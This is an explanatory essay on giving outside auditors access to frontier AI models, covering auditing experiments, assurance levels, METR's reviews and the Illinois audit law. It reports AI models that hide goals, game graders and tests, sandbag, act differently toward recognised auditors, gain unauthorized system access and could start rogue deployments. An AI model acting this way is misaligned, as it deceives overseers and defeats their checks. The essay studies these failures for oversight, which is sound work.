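Reasoning traces are the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that these traces help an auditor distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or holds back. However, some developers show outsiders only summaries of the traces, and a model may leave out of its trace what drove its answer.

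An auditor with access to a model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input) might train a small detector, called a probe, to recognize the activations that accompany lies. The auditor might also briefly retrain a copy of the model to see whether it suddenly gets better at a task.

Researchers call partial access to a model's internals "grey-box" access, but they don't apply the label consistently. Casper and colleagues include access to the probability the model gave to each possible next word, while Brundage and colleagues place those probabilities in an assurance level they describe as black-box. A contract should therefore list exactly what the auditor gets.

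Training data can show whether the model was trained on the questions in a safety test. Logs record details such as who opened the weights, when a test ran and how much computing a training run used.

Internal documents, such as release checklists, incident reports and minutes, help an auditor establish whether the company followed its own rules. If the company promised in its framework not to sell any model before a biology test, the dates on the test results and the release approval should show whether it kept that promise. The auditor can then use interviews to help check whether the documents match what people do. For example, an engineer may admit that she approves every request for access to the weights without reading it, even though the log lists each one as properly approved.

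Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access. Before a release, outside evaluators may get no access, less than a week of access, or more than 20 working days. With more time, they can design their own tests, fix mistakes and repeat surprising results.

### Experiments that compare access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access wasn't enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor has to guess where to look. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With access to the weights, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently and check for dormant abilities by retraining the model.

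A 2025 exercise tested this argument. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated graders used in its training, even by exploiting their mistakes. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams that didn't know the goal then investigated the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only query the model and failed, as Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The successful teams used a tool that breaks activations down into recognizable concepts, prompts that got the model to reveal its goal, and searches of the training data.

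This is suggestive, but only one team had limited access. If access made no difference and one of four equally skilled teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with limited access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The data may have made the task unusually easy, because it included invented documents about the graders' mistakes. A real developer's training data is unlikely to contain such a description of its model's flaws.

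In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave the same challenge to an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, and the agent also uncovered the goal. In one example, it found signs in the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder challenge. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed an ability by underperforming on some tests. Another team, of three or four people, had to find them. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people, and could question the models and run probes on their activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, when tossing a coin for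 each would have got two or three right on average. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models. This exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Retraining on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

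Retraining may therefore be more useful for measuring a model's abilities than for proving deception. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack doesn't need to know why it did badly at first. The experiment involved only one team of investigators. Their opponents had built models to fool them, so real models might be easier to audit. But the experiment shows that skilled people with deep access can still wrongly accuse an honest developer.

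Human teams are scarce and can't repeat a game once they know the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for about 11,600 runs in all. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behavior.

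With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In the most successful one, a second AI model wrote many pieces of raw text for the target to continue. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they made the investigator slightly worse than with chat alone.

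The investigator often had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A white-box tool detected activity related to competitive programming, but the investigator then asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and today's best models or human experts might use the same evidence better.

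A public interface may still not be enough, because the best black-box tools needed functions that a commercial chat service may not allow, such as writing the start of the model's answer or getting it to write the user's next message. An auditor should therefore ask for these functions even if the developer refuses to share the weights. Access to an earlier version of the model could also help. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes two ways of comparing a retrained model with a reference version, one using the weights and the other using only output probabilities.

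Knowing where to look may matter as much as having the right tools. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, another auditing game, the methods that worked on language models needed hints about the kind of situation in which the bad behavior appeared. A real auditor could get such hints from incident reports and the developer's own test results, which are much less dangerous to share than weights.

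Goyal and colleagues tested whether other resources could make up for limited access. They trained probes for three audit tasks, varying how much of a model each probe could access, how many queries it got and how large it was.

Extra queries helped more than access to the model's internals in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. With a reasonably large probe, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the quantity being estimated is a difference between averages of the model's outputs.

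Another task was to detect a developer that secretly swapped the model's answer to one question for its answer to another. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating honest from dishonest answers, the probe stayed at about 0.5 when it had only the model's yes-or-no predictions, however many queries it got. With access to all the model's internal layers, it averaged roughly 0.7.

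A probe with access to one internal layer and 100 conversations scored 0.92 at detecting lies by four language models. Without internal access, the score reached only 0.90, even with 3,000 conversations. But probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on new kinds, and more access sometimes made this worse. An auditor who relied on such a probe could be confident but wrong, since nobody knows in advance how a frontier model might lie.

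Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and developers could negotiate over these resources as a package. For example, a developer that won't share internals might offer many more queries. That would be a fair trade for the question about two groups of people, but a poor one for detecting swapped answers.

The first two tasks used tiny models, so the exact numbers won't carry over to frontier audits. None of these experiments varied access to logs, internal documents or staff, which an auditor needs most when checking whether a company kept its promises.

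### When a model recognizes the auditor

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors need at least black-box access, partly because the results of black-box testing are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if a model behaves differently with an auditor than with other users.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *User awareness in frontier models*, the Transluce study that Krywko reported. They gave Claude 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities outside AI, and ordinary Americans. Each user's name, email address and occupation appeared where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would normally put them. Claude did the same four tasks for each identity, with about 100 items per task: predicting its own behavior in ethical dilemmas,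 estimating its chances of solving hard problems, grading answers, and responding to borderline harmful requests.

Claude was less confident with the well-known AI figures than with ordinary Americans. Its confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower, and its confidence that it would solve the hard problems was 1.5 points lower. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These average differences are small, but the differences for some individuals were much larger. With Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behavior was 5.0 points lower, nearly eight standard deviations below the ordinary users' average. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious.

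The other person with the largest overall effect was Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. Zhong and colleagues stress that the results imply nothing about the people, and that developers almost certainly didn't intend the effect. But it is awkward for auditing that a model reacts so strongly to someone who investigates models.

Models might respond differently to auditors even if the auditors aren't famous. The invented people with AI employers also affected Claude, though less. When the researchers repeated most of the experiment on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, the second-largest effect came from an invented employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

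The pattern extends beyond Claude and GLM. In a smaller test of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident when the user was Askell, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Reading the models' reasoning traces would rarely have revealed this. The newest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 3% of traces, compared with 64% for the older GLM-4.6.

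The study mostly measured what models predicted about themselves and how they graded answers, and the researchers chose tasks on which a pilot had already found an effect. It therefore doesn't show that models behave more safely for auditors. Claude refused borderline requests outright about as often for well-known AI figures as for everyone else.

Still, an auditor could take a simple precaution by running some tests twice, once openly and once under invented but realistic identities. The developer would have to allow this and keep the auditor's real name and email address out of the model's input. An evaluator working inside the company on a company account would be especially easy to recognize.

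### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and skepticism in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access of those below it.

| Level | Time | Main access | Trust in the company's statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; reasoning traces; a few internal documents and interviews | Takes them largely at face value |
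| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes no active deception |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights of all models; all training data; authority to examine anything | Checks all important claims, but assumes its monitoring tools work |
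| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Assumes the company may be trying hard to cheat |

An AAL-1 auditor could report that three weeks of testing had found no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor couldn't rule out abilities that take more skill to bring out, or a second model that the company hadn't mentioned. An AAL-2 auditor could report having repeated some of the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. That should catch sloppiness and selective reporting, but a company could still hide problems in areas the auditor didn't sample. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more.

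They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical and organizational reasons. At AAL-3, auditors would have to account for the company's computing, so that it couldn't hide a major training run, and this is difficult to do well. Auditors would also need automated monitoring to notice when a model had changed, and the field hasn't agreed on how large a change should invalidate an earlier conclusion.

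AAL-4 would require several independent teams and records that the company couldn't secretly alter. Auditors might destroy sample chips to check for tampering. The nearest precedent is arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

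Charnock and colleagues offer a simpler scale for tests of dangerous capabilities, with three levels that describe only access, information and time. They suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update to an existing model, while white-box access might suit a model whose release depends on the result. That advice is hard to apply in an annual audit, because a developer may release several models between audits.

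### Where the Illinois audit falls

Illinois entitles an auditor to materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. Checking compliance takes different materials from judging safety.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the score exceeds 20%. To check compliance, an auditor needs the test records, the release records and proof that the developer tested the same version it released. The auditor might also interview the people who ran the test. With this evidence, the auditor could establish that the developer kept its promise without querying the model.

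To judge safety, the auditor would have to ask whether 20% is a sensible limit and whether the model could have scored higher. That would take a helpful-only version, permission to retrain it, a biologist and much more time. A developer could reasonably argue that the Illinois audit doesn't require any of this.

The Illinois audit therefore doesn't match a single level. It may need less access to models than AAL-1 provides, but a good check of whether a company followed its rules all year needs the logs, interviews and direct evidence of AAL-2. The act doesn't guarantee auditors all of these, and an auditor who accepted the company's account of most things would be working at about AAL-1.

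An audit funded by the developer couldn't reach AAL-3, however much access it included, because Brundage and colleagues require someone else to fund audits at that level. They also want an oversight body to receive the full report, and Illinois has no such body.

The act's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk blurs the line between compliance and safety. If a developer publicly claims that its model can't help build a biological weapon, an auditor could argue that checking the claim requires access to the model. The developer might reply that the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor needs to see only the evidence behind the claim. Either way, a developer that makes fewer safety claims gives its auditor fewer reasons to ask for access.

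Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods, because readers can't interpret an audit's results without that information. The Illinois report has to describe both, so a careful reader should be able to estimate the audit's assurance level even though the act doesn't mention one.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers' most serious objection to deep access is that the weights could be stolen. A helpful-only version of the model is also dangerous if the wrong people can use it, even if the weights never leave the company. These risks weigh heavily against giving an auditor a copy of the model, but only weakly against showing logs and test records, which are most of what a compliance audit needs.

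Trade secrets are harder to separate from the evidence. Training data and internal test results reveal how a company builds its models, and even word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This will be difficult to avoid with only a handful of qualified auditors. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. The success of black-box tools in *AuditBench* gives Google's claim some support for behavior, but testing a model's answers can't show whether a company followed its security rules.

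On-site review is the simplest protection. Auditors read documents in a supervised room, using accounts that expire automatically and record every file they open. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members can see a rival's confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict. The same rule could keep an auditor who has seen one developer's training methods from advising another, but it would require more experts, who are scarce.

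Remote analysis can protect the weights while allowing white-box tests. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor can run almost any analysis on the developer's servers and receive the results, but can't copy the weights. The main weakness is that the developer may see what the auditor is looking for and prepare the model for the next test. The auditor also has to trust that the server is running the right model, a problem similar to the swapped answers that Goyal and colleagues studied. An AAL-2 auditor would check this by comparing statistical "signatures" of the tested model and the public one.

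A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run a program on data without letting either side read what is inside. It can hide the test from the developer as well as the model from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried one such system only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

By August 2026, AVERI had used an enclave to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the procedure. AVERI and Google first approved the code that would run, and the hardware proved that the enclave was running that code. Google's weights and AVERI's questions then entered the enclave encrypted. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its run. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its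 own private questions.

This is progress, because Google hadn't seen the questions and so couldn't tune the model to them, and AVERI never had to hold the weights. But AVERI learned only how the model answered, and Flash-Lite was a small model, far from Google's most capable. White-box analysis in an enclave would be harder to arrange, since activations can reveal how a model works.

Cost is the weakest objection, because even an AAL-2 audit would be a small expense for any company the Illinois act covers. A developer's staff time may be scarcer than its money, because the security engineers who would set up an auditor's access are often the ones who protect the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards, so that companies don't negotiate every arrangement from scratch.

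## What access outside evaluators have been given

Some frontier developers have already voluntarily given outsiders access despite these obstacles. Nearly all the cases with published terms involve METR. METR's *Updates* page lists ten company-specific reviews or tests from October 2025 to early November 2026, seven at Anthropic and three at OpenAI.

These cases are a selected sample, because a company that expects to come out badly can decline, and an evaluator who is turned away usually has nothing to publish. They are therefore good evidence of what a willing company can show an outsider, but not of what a reluctant one would do under the Illinois act.

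### Reviews of a company's own report

METR's earlier agreements sometimes required it to get the company's approval before publishing an evaluation, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Lucas Sato said the published version left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had given OpenAI. Sato said none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions, but readers could not verify that.

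In October 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed sabotage risk, the risk that a model secretly undermines the people or systems that rely on it (METR 2025). METR saw drafts with and without redactions, and Anthropic gave it further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. METR could therefore judge whether the redactions were justified, and found that on balance they were. This is one of the more useful things a reviewer can do for the public, because readers can't judge redactions without seeing the text that was removed.

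METR did a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It reviewed a version of Anthropic's report dated February 11 and a revised version that Anthropic shared on March 3, then published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed (METR, 2026). METR found most of the evidence clearly presented but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

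METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what it had seen: five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It published that finding with an updated review, in which it anticipated changes to the public report. So a voluntary reviewer can publish an unfavorable finding and still be invited back.

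In each of these reviews, Anthropic made the case and METR assessed it. If Anthropic had overlooked a risk or an incident, METR would have had to notice the gap from outside. Answers to two dozen questions help, but they are the company's own account. Dario Amodei has conceded as much about Anthropic's long public reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

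A company may not know what it has left out of the material it gives evaluators. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August 2026, while compiling material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that the scan had missed. SecurityWeek reported that this batch contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. METR's investigation led to the discovery, but only because Anthropic's staff noticed the missing batch and disclosed its contents.

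### A pilot at four companies

From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning traces, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

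The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company decided which of its own non-public information could appear, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that this judgment was subjective.

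Each company could also leave the pilot without anyone announcing it, any time before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had withdrawn because METR found something alarming, the published report could look the same.

METR openly acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it made these allowances without any fee at stake. Paying auditors from a public fund wouldn't remove the pressure to stay on good terms with developers if developers could still decide which auditors get access.

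Two smaller exercises came closer to testing a company's controls. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found vulnerabilities. Each exercise took only three to six person-weeks and found weaknesses that the company's own staff had apparently missed. An Illinois auditor could similarly test an approval step for access to model weights.

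### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest published stay was at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

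That comes to a little over six person-months, about a sixth of the 40 in the earlier example of an Illinois audit. METR spent it mainly on studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4 times. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

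Readers can't do much to resolve that uncertainty. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk under review. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second expert's reading would be most valuable.

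METR had negotiated two rights that made the redactions less damaging. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and it could say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. It used these rights to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The stay also showed why private access is worth having. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though less than twofold, but didn't show how close the estimate was to two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and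 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would test the finished product, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies. Krywko reported that the evaluators at Anthropic would also have a right to publish their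 findings.

The best argument for embedding evaluators is that some dangers arise long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the dates support it. An embedded evaluator can also see whether a rule works when nobody has prepared for a visit.

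Maurice Chiodo and Lilian Edwards fear that evaluators who share an office and a social life with a company's staff will gradually take its side. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors work for a government. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, has too many personal ties to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

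Gyges is right about authority, but goes too far in dismissing METR's work. METR told the public that Anthropic's case was inadequate in May, and that its early warning threshold might have been crossed in November. An evaluator can be too close to a company to regulate it and still publish findings the company dislikes. However, the concern about familiarity is about its effects over years, and no embedded team has been in place for more than a few months. It would be sensible to rotate the evaluators and have colleagues who have never worked at the company review their conclusions, if there were enough people.

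Redaction is the other point of dispute. Amodei would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding simply because it was unfavorable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company reserving such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

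Chiodo's position seems too strict. An evaluator who finds a way around the protections on the model weights shouldn't publish it, and any workable scheme needs a way to prevent that. Edwards's objection is harder to answer, because many findings are both sensitive and unfavorable. For example, an evaluator might find that 43 people can copy the weights, instead of the promised 40, and that the approval step fails when the server is busy. The company could justifiably remove the detail about the server. It might also argue that the number 43 helps attackers, when its real worry is the broken promise. Amodei's rule forbids this, but if Anthropic applies the rule to itself, only its own staff and the evaluator will know whether it has complied.

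### What Anthropic has put into practice

Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture on September 18. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. A large joint investment with a company that also trains its staff on Claude fits poorly with Anthropic's condition that evaluators not depend on it.

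On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR's team employee-like access. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. It also cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may make true and important observations that other evaluators can't easily repeat.

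Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. But Anthropic can still require redactions. In its November assessment, for example, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but most of its best evidence for them stayed private.

Nolan (2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*) called the access permanent, but it will last only as long as Anthropic wants it to, unless a law requires it. In November, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation and listed them separately from testing and auditing. That separation makes sense because someone who has spent a year helping a company find its weak points shouldn't also sign its annual audit. California's AB 1405 stops auditors from evaluating their own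 earlier work for the same reason.

Anthropic's June policy framework is weaker on access than the September commitment but stronger on enforcement, because it suggests letting a government agency step in if an evaluator has too little time or access. According to The Decoder's summary, large developers would have to hire an evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect and release a risk report at least every six months. Under the September commitment, evaluators get a desk inside the company and their own right to publish, but they have no agency to turn to if the company stops answering their questions. A good law would combine the commitment's access and publication rights with the framework's agency enforcement.

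### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely employees can speak.

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three wrote an open letter a week later denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

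In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports that Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody explained further. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

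The two accounts could both be true. An employee with permission to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company's rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI didn't specify what the researchers had shared, so outsiders can't tell whether either happened here. The case doesn't prove that OpenAI punishes people for helping evaluators. OpenAI and METR also didn't visibly stop working together. METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring on October 22, although that work may have predated the dismissals.

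But colleagues can become more careful without knowing who was right, because they know that someone whose job included talking to METR lost it in a dispute over how he did so. The three researchers wrote that they feared this had made people at OpenAI afraid to speak. If so, auditors could be missing a lot of information without realizing it. The engineer in the earlier example, who approves every request for access to the weights without reading it, has no obligation to volunteer that fact. She might mention it informally to an evaluator she trusts, but probably not if she thinks she could lose her job over the conversation.

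A company could give its staff a written list of what they may discuss with an evaluator, and a way to get a quick answer about anything else. It would then have a fairer basis for disciplining someone who ignored the list, and staff who followed it would know they wouldn't be disciplined.

### Which terms a statute would have to fix

In about a year, the access developers voluntarily gave outside evaluators grew from reading a company's draft report to working inside the company with its internal models, data and staff. Evaluators found weaknesses in monitoring systems, published criticism and showed that a public estimate was more reassuring than the private one. None of this required a law, and a poorly written law could make access worse if developers started giving evaluators only the legal minimum.

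However, most of the published reviews assessed how dangerous a company's models were. The Illinois audit checks whether the company followed its rules, so these cases provide little evidence of how a developer would respond to a request for a full year of access logs. The companies also kept control over several of the terms that matter most when a finding is bad. The table compares those terms with the Illinois act.

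| Term | Voluntary practice | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the review | Companies in the four-company pilot could leave silently | The developer must have a yearly audit, but can change auditors without explanation |
| Access | Models, internal data and interviews, by agreement | "Reasonably necessary" materials; no mention of models or staff |
| Publishing | METR publishes its own report | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy |
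| Redaction | The company decides; METR can disclose whether its findings depend on what is missing | The developer decides, and describes each redaction and its reason |
| Employees who talk | Company policy | The whistleblower section doesn't mention auditors |

Illinois solves the biggest problem with voluntary review, which is that a company can refuse it. But its auditors will have fewer publication rights than METR negotiated for itself. The simplest improvement would be to let an auditor state publicly, in its own words, whether its conclusions depend on anything the developer has redacted. This would reveal no secrets and would make a misleading redaction riskier for the developer.

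An auditor who depends on the developer for future work may hesitate to use that right, so someone else should be able to settle disputes over redactions. A state official with security clearance could read the disputed passages in confidence and decide whether the stated reason for redacting them is valid. The act would also need to entitle auditors to interview staff and protect employees who answer honestly. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy the law by handing over documents while preventing the employees who understand them from talking freely.

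## How audits under different states' laws would fit together

A frontier developer sells the same models in every state, so complying with Illinois law may not be enough. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. A developer can therefore write one frontier AI framework for all three states, and an auditor who has checked it for Illinois has already checked much of what another state might require.

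### One developer from 2028 to the end of 2029

Suppose a developer in San Francisco hires an auditor in March 2028. The auditor waits until September to have some months of records to examine, then works at the developer's offices for five months. The table compares this audit's timeline with the legal dates, including those in the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill that would require a similar yearly check.

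| Date | Legal event | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois framework and audit duties begin; California's criteria for IVOs are due | Publishes its framework |
| March 2028 | | Hires an auditor |
| July 1, 2028 | New York's accreditation rules are due, if the bill passes | |
| September 2028 | | The audit begins in San Francisco |
| January 1, 2029 | California bans unregistered covered audits; New York limits developers to accredited verifiers, if the bill passes | The audit is still under way |
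| January 31, 2029 | | Receives the report |
| March 2, 2029 | Illinois deadline for publishing this report | Publishes a summary and a redacted copy |
| December 31, 2029 | Latest date for hiring the second auditor, on one reading of the Illinois act | Hires its second auditor |

The last date is uncertain because the Illinois act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor. That could mean once each calendar year or within 12 months of the previous contract. Under the second reading, the developer would have to sign again by March 2029.

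Under California law, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit on or after January 1, 2029, without registering. The state agency must have the registry ready by that date but doesn't have to start issuing registration numbers until then. Unless the agency processes applications early, an auditor in the middle of a job could go days or weeks without a number.

Illinois's review of its law also comes too early. By January 1, 2029, two months before this developer has to publish its first audit, the state's emergency management agency must send the legislature a report with any recommended changes to the act.

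### Do California's rules cover an Illinois audit?

Under AB 1405, a covered AI audit assesses the controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". The definition doesn't specify which state, but it probably means California. The text reproduced by CalMatters requires auditors to list the California laws under which they conduct covered audits. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, the companion bill, also refers to "applicable California legal requirements".

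Even on that reading, an Illinois audit could be covered. Most of the controls that an Illinois auditor tests, such as the approval step for access to model weights, are also ones the developer needs in order to follow its framework under California's SB 53. In 2025, AB 1405 defined a covered audit as one required by a state statute, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The enacted definition depends instead on what the auditor examines, so it's harder to argue that an audit falls outside the law because Illinois ordered it.

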